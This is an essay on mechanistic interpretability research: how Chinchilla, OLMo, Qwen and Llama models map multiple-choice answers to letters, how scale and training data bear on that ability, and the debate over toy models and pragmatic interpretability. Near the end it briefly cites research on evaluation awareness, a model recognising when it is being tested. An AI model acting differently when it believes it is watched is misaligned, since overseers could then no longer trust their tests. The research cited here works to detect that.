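In the model Lieberum and colleagues studied, the heads that look up the answer's letter attend to the letters themselves. The researchers might have expected something closer to an induction head, where the model copies each letter forward to the answer text that follows it, then attends to the right text and reads off the letter. Nothing stored at "(C)" can depend on the text of answer C, which comes later, so the model must choose an answer by some other means and use these heads to look up its letter. Later letters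 are a partial exception, because they can carry information about whether an earlier answer was right.

The other route seems to involve "content gatherer" heads, of which 24.18 is the main example. They attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer, and their output helps form the query that the correct letter heads use. The researchers called their evidence for this part preliminary.

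They then asked what the query and key contain. After subtracting the average query and key, they could reduce what remained to three dimensions without making the heads any worse at MMLU questions. One would expect three, since four points equally far apart form a tetrahedron, and the keys for A, B, C and D roughly did so. The three dimensions may have represented a label's place in the list, such as "second item", in which case the compressed heads should also work with other labels.

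| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | The compressed heads recover between a third and a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The whole model does badly, and the heads hardly attend to the numbers |

The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were shorter. Halving the length of both cuts the attention score to a quarter. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a general "nth item" feature together with something specific to the letters A to D. They also described the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only approximately correct.

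The MLPs were even more specialised. Most helped when one or two particular letters were correct, but had little effect or even did harm when the answer was another letter. An ability that looks general from the outside therefore depends partly on components that help with only some answers.

### Size, training data and date

The scores of the three Chinchilla models suggest that answering multiple-choice questions by letter requires a large model. In a footnote, however, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the scores may instead reflect how rare such questions are in the training data, since the task is probably not hard for a neural network to learn. They didn't test this, but later work makes it possible to check.

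The early evidence was also less precise than it looked. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports near-chance MMLU scores for 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The next sizes up in its comparison had 70 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the ability could have appeared anywhere between 7 billion parameters and those sizes. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) notes that listing the choices in the prompt tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which created an "arguably misleading" appearance of sudden improvement.

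Much smaller models now pass the test. The newer scores below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and all the models received five worked examples.

| Model | Year | Parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 7 billion | 26% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 0.5 billion | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 1 billion | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 52.8% |
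| Qwen3 | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 73.0% |

A model with half a billion parameters can thus do what the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could not. Release date alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma 3 1B is newer and twice as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B but still scores close to chance. Training data is the obvious remaining candidate. Qwen3's developers trained every size on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia was trained on, and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text, including textbooks and question-answering material. But the model families also differ in other ways, so the table can't show that training data is the cause.

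Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, changed the data directly. They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and described their accuracy with this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the training compute, and c is the threshold below which a model only guesses. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. On MMLU this advantage was about 7 percentage points.

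The researchers then trained all 56 models for a little longer on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The newer models' advantage disappeared because older models improved far more, and many that had scored at chance made double-digit gains. Each model saw the 30 million tokens of extra questions three times, which adds up to 0.03% of the text used to train Pythia. That is too little to teach a model much of the knowledge needed for MMLU. It seems likely that the models mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, as Lieberum and colleagues had supposed.

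As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some of the older models, and this recreated the gap between old and new. The experiment left out models trained with fewer than 7 × 10²¹ operations. By the usual calculation, that would exclude Pythia-2.8B and everything smaller, so the experiment provides no evidence about the smallest models.

After the adjustment, accuracy still rises with compute because larger models have learned more of the answers. But matching an answer to its letter no longer seems to require a large model.

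Following one model through training also helps separate the effect of training length from that of size. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, OLMo-7B began to learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter only after about 400 billion tokens. Before that, it chose letters at random, although scoring it on the text of the answers already showed that it was learning the material. Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because the two families learned from different text, but it suggests that a Pythia model may lack this ability because its training ended too soon.

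Small size can still delay the ability. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) tracked models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters over their first 200 billion training tokens. Their scores on standard MMLU were mostly noise, and only one 3-billion-parameter design pulled clearly ahead, at around 180 billion tokens. On a modified MMLU, the larger models scored higher throughout.

Whether a model acquires an ability also depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on data with only a small share of MMLU-style questions fell into separate groups, some good at the test and some poor, although their loss on ordinary text formed one smooth distribution. A comparison with only one model at each size, such as the Chinchilla comparison, can therefore make a gradual change in the chance of success look like a sharp threshold.

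### The same task in smaller models

Once models with a few billion parameters could answer multiple-choice questions by letter, researchers outside DeepMind could study how they did it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) analysed Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. One of their tests states the answer in the prompt: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models they considered named the colour correctly every time, so any error in choosing the letter had to come from the format.

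The researchers used three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and the letters Q, Z, R and X) and moved the correct answer through all four positions, so always choosing "A" would score only 25%. This precaution matters for small models because some, such as the GPT-2 models, are biased towards "A". Other researchers found that changing a single set of MLP weights greatly reduced this bias, which suggests that a model's failure at a task may still be worth explaining.

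In OLMo 7B, patching suggested that the choice reaches the end of the prompt at layer 24, where a single head accounted for most of the effect. Heads in a few later layers then raised the logit of the chosen letter, with one to four of the 32 heads in each layer producing nearly all of the increase. The MLPs raised the logits of all the options about equally. Chinchilla's MLPs, by contrast, often raised particular letters more than others, so the roles of heads and MLPs vary between models.

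When the prompt used the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of OLMo and Qwen first favoured A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the right set at layer 29 in OLMo and layer 23 in Qwen. This didn't happen with the numbers 1 to 4. The finding makes more concrete what Lieberum and colleagues saw in Chinchilla, where the mechanism also depended partly on the familiar letters. Nobody has reported testing whether Chinchilla makes the same late switch.

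Wiegreffe and colleagues also used OLMo's checkpoints. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, the model went from near chance to almost perfect on the colour test, but still did poorly on harder questions. A test that requires no knowledge can therefore show when a model learns the format, which is harder to see from its MMLU score alone.

Researchers deduced from Chinchilla's attention patterns that the model chooses an answer before it looks up the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found more direct support for this deduction in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to predict the model's choice from its activations at different places in the prompt. They then reassigned the letters at random, kept the answers in the same order, and tested the same classifiers again.

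| Place in the prompt | Predicting the position of the chosen answer | Predicting its letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last answer | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails in every layer |
| "Answer: (" | Fails near the output | Accurate in the late layers |

Just after the list of answers, then, the models represent which answer they have chosen, but they represent its letter only at the position where they have to write it. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also changed activations along the directions the classifiers had found. They report that the results support the same two stages.

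The models differed in a way that bears on the "nth item" idea. Shuffling the labels hardly changed how Llama represented the order of the list, but it changed Qwen3's representation a good deal, as if Qwen3 mixed an item's position with its letter's place in the alphabet. Chinchilla's heads seem to fall between the two.

These studies cover models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and in all of them attention heads near the end of the computation bring the right label to the output. This is a match in function, the weakest kind of correspondence between circuits on Trott's list. Unusually, researchers first described the mechanism in the large model and then found similar ones in smaller models.

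### Whether lessons from toy models carry over

Nanda, who also worked on the Chinchilla study, had made the case for toy models in 2022. He accepted that people ultimately care about large models, but gave two reasons to study small ones. First, some circuits recur in larger models, and finding them where they are easy to see makes them easier to recognise elsewhere. His main example was the induction head. Second, researchers learn how to reverse-engineer a network by working on toy models, including which concepts help, which tools work, and where they fail. He was less sure of the second reason, and had already noticed that some techniques worked well in toy models but less well in others.

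He guessed that the lessons carry over well enough to justify a good deal of exploration, along with careful tests of how far they do. He called whether they do an important scientific question without an obvious answer, and expected to learn something even if he was wrong.

Later evidence partly supports the first reason. Induction heads recur, although researchers dispute how much they contribute to in-context learning, and Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of several circuits throughout Pythia. The Chinchilla study is a fair test of the second reason. The tools carried over, but identifying what the components represent remained difficult, and Lieberum and colleagues described their results as noisy and at times contradictory.

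Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, objected in 2023 less to the small models than to the tasks. People can write a short program that picks out the name that hasn't been repeated, or the larger of two numbers, so these problems don't need a neural network. Casper argued that the hard part of this research is forming a hypothesis about what the network does, and that a task with a known solution removes that part. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would explain behaviour no one could program. Casper added that papers rarely explained how researchers had chosen a task, so readers couldn't tell how many attempts on other tasks had failed, and that the work took a great deal of expert labour.

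This criticism also applies to Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because matching an answer to its letter is algorithmic, like the tasks on which circuit analysis had already succeeded. They did not study how the model finds the answer. Using a larger model doesn't remove the problem if researchers still study only behaviour they could have programmed themselves. Gao and colleagues similarly doubted that anyone could have found the bracket-counting circuit in their own small models without knowing the task.

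Even an easy task can have a solution that no programmer would write. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found components that lower the score of the correct name, and spare components that take over when others fail. Their initial hypothesis included neither. So a simple task doesn't guarantee that researchers know the mechanism in advance, though it does help them notice when the model departs from what they expected.

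One reader replied to Casper that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper did not dispute the history, but answered that toy problems in interpretability are qualitatively easier than real ones, and that six years of work on circuits should by then have produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Researchers could test the first claim by trying their methods on tasks with no known solution, but the second depends on how long basic research should be given to produce useful tools.

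In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the whole approach. They write that despite years of effort it "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. If they are right, moving from small models to large ones would not help. As evidence of declining confidence, they write in the article's newsletter edition that DeepMind lowered the priority of its mechanistic interpretability work. The version on the website of its publisher, AI Frontiers, correctly limits this claim to sparse autoencoders.

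The sentence about insight is too strong if taken literally. Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict that their model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. But such examples concern narrow behaviours in weak models. The most useful fact about multiple-choice questions is that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could identify answers it couldn't express as letters. Researchers found this by scoring the model's outputs in two ways, without needing to examine its internals.

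### What to work on

Part of the argument is about how researchers should spend their time rather than what small models can show. Casper thought exploratory work on toy models should continue but should not make up most of the field's effort. Nanda's 2022 position is compatible with that, since he never said what share of the effort should go to such work.

Nanda's priorities have since changed. He now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team wants to work directly on problems it considers critical to the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for those problems and can be run on today's models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,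 Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, adding a direction to Claude Sonnet's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

A proxy task of this kind needs a model that has the behaviour. GPT-2 small can't replace a model that recognises when it is being tested, however well researchers understand its circuits. But the change of course concerns the purpose of the work, and it doesn't imply that Nanda was wrong about which circuits recur. It also doesn't rule out using small models for proxy tasks they can do.

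Critics of the pragmatic approach mostly disagree with it about how progress happens. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues, in what they call a provocative form, that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. This is a good reason to keep some research free of immediate targets. But many lines of research with no clear use never become useful, so the argument can't show that studying circuits in small models in particular will be worth the effort.

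Another reply, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that a field can't easily measure understanding and successful interventions separately, because the second measure displaces the first. The multiple-choice work gives some reason for this worry, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' extra training raises a model's score without revealing how the model picks the answer letter. The same work is also a reason to use the tests, because without them researchers would have had little idea that the format was the obstacle.

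A 2026 essay defending small models grants that some phenomena appear only at scale. It proposes that researchers first understand small networks completely, then check which principles hold in large ones, which fail and which return in another form. It cites Judah Folkman, whose drugs had cured cancer in laboratory mice, and who told a reporter that the result meant doctors could probably cure a mouse. The essay treats this as a good way to state a finding, because it stays within the evidence and the finding is still worth having. Its examples are networks that compute Boolean formulas or do modular arithmetic, where people know the right computation exactly, so the models it defends are even less like a chatbot than GPT-2 small is.

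The comparison with mice is imperfect because mice do get cancer, while a small model without the behaviour in question is more like an animal that can't catch the disease. Medical researchers can often give an animal the disease, however, and training can do something similar for a model. Giving Pythia-410M the extra multiple-choice training would take about an hour on a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second. If the model learned to answer by letter, researchers could look for correct letter heads among its 384 heads, instead of Chinchilla's 5,120, and check whether they treat unfamiliar labels as the larger model's do. But the deliberately trained model might reach the same answers by a different mechanism, and would then be a poor guide to the large one despite having the right behaviour.
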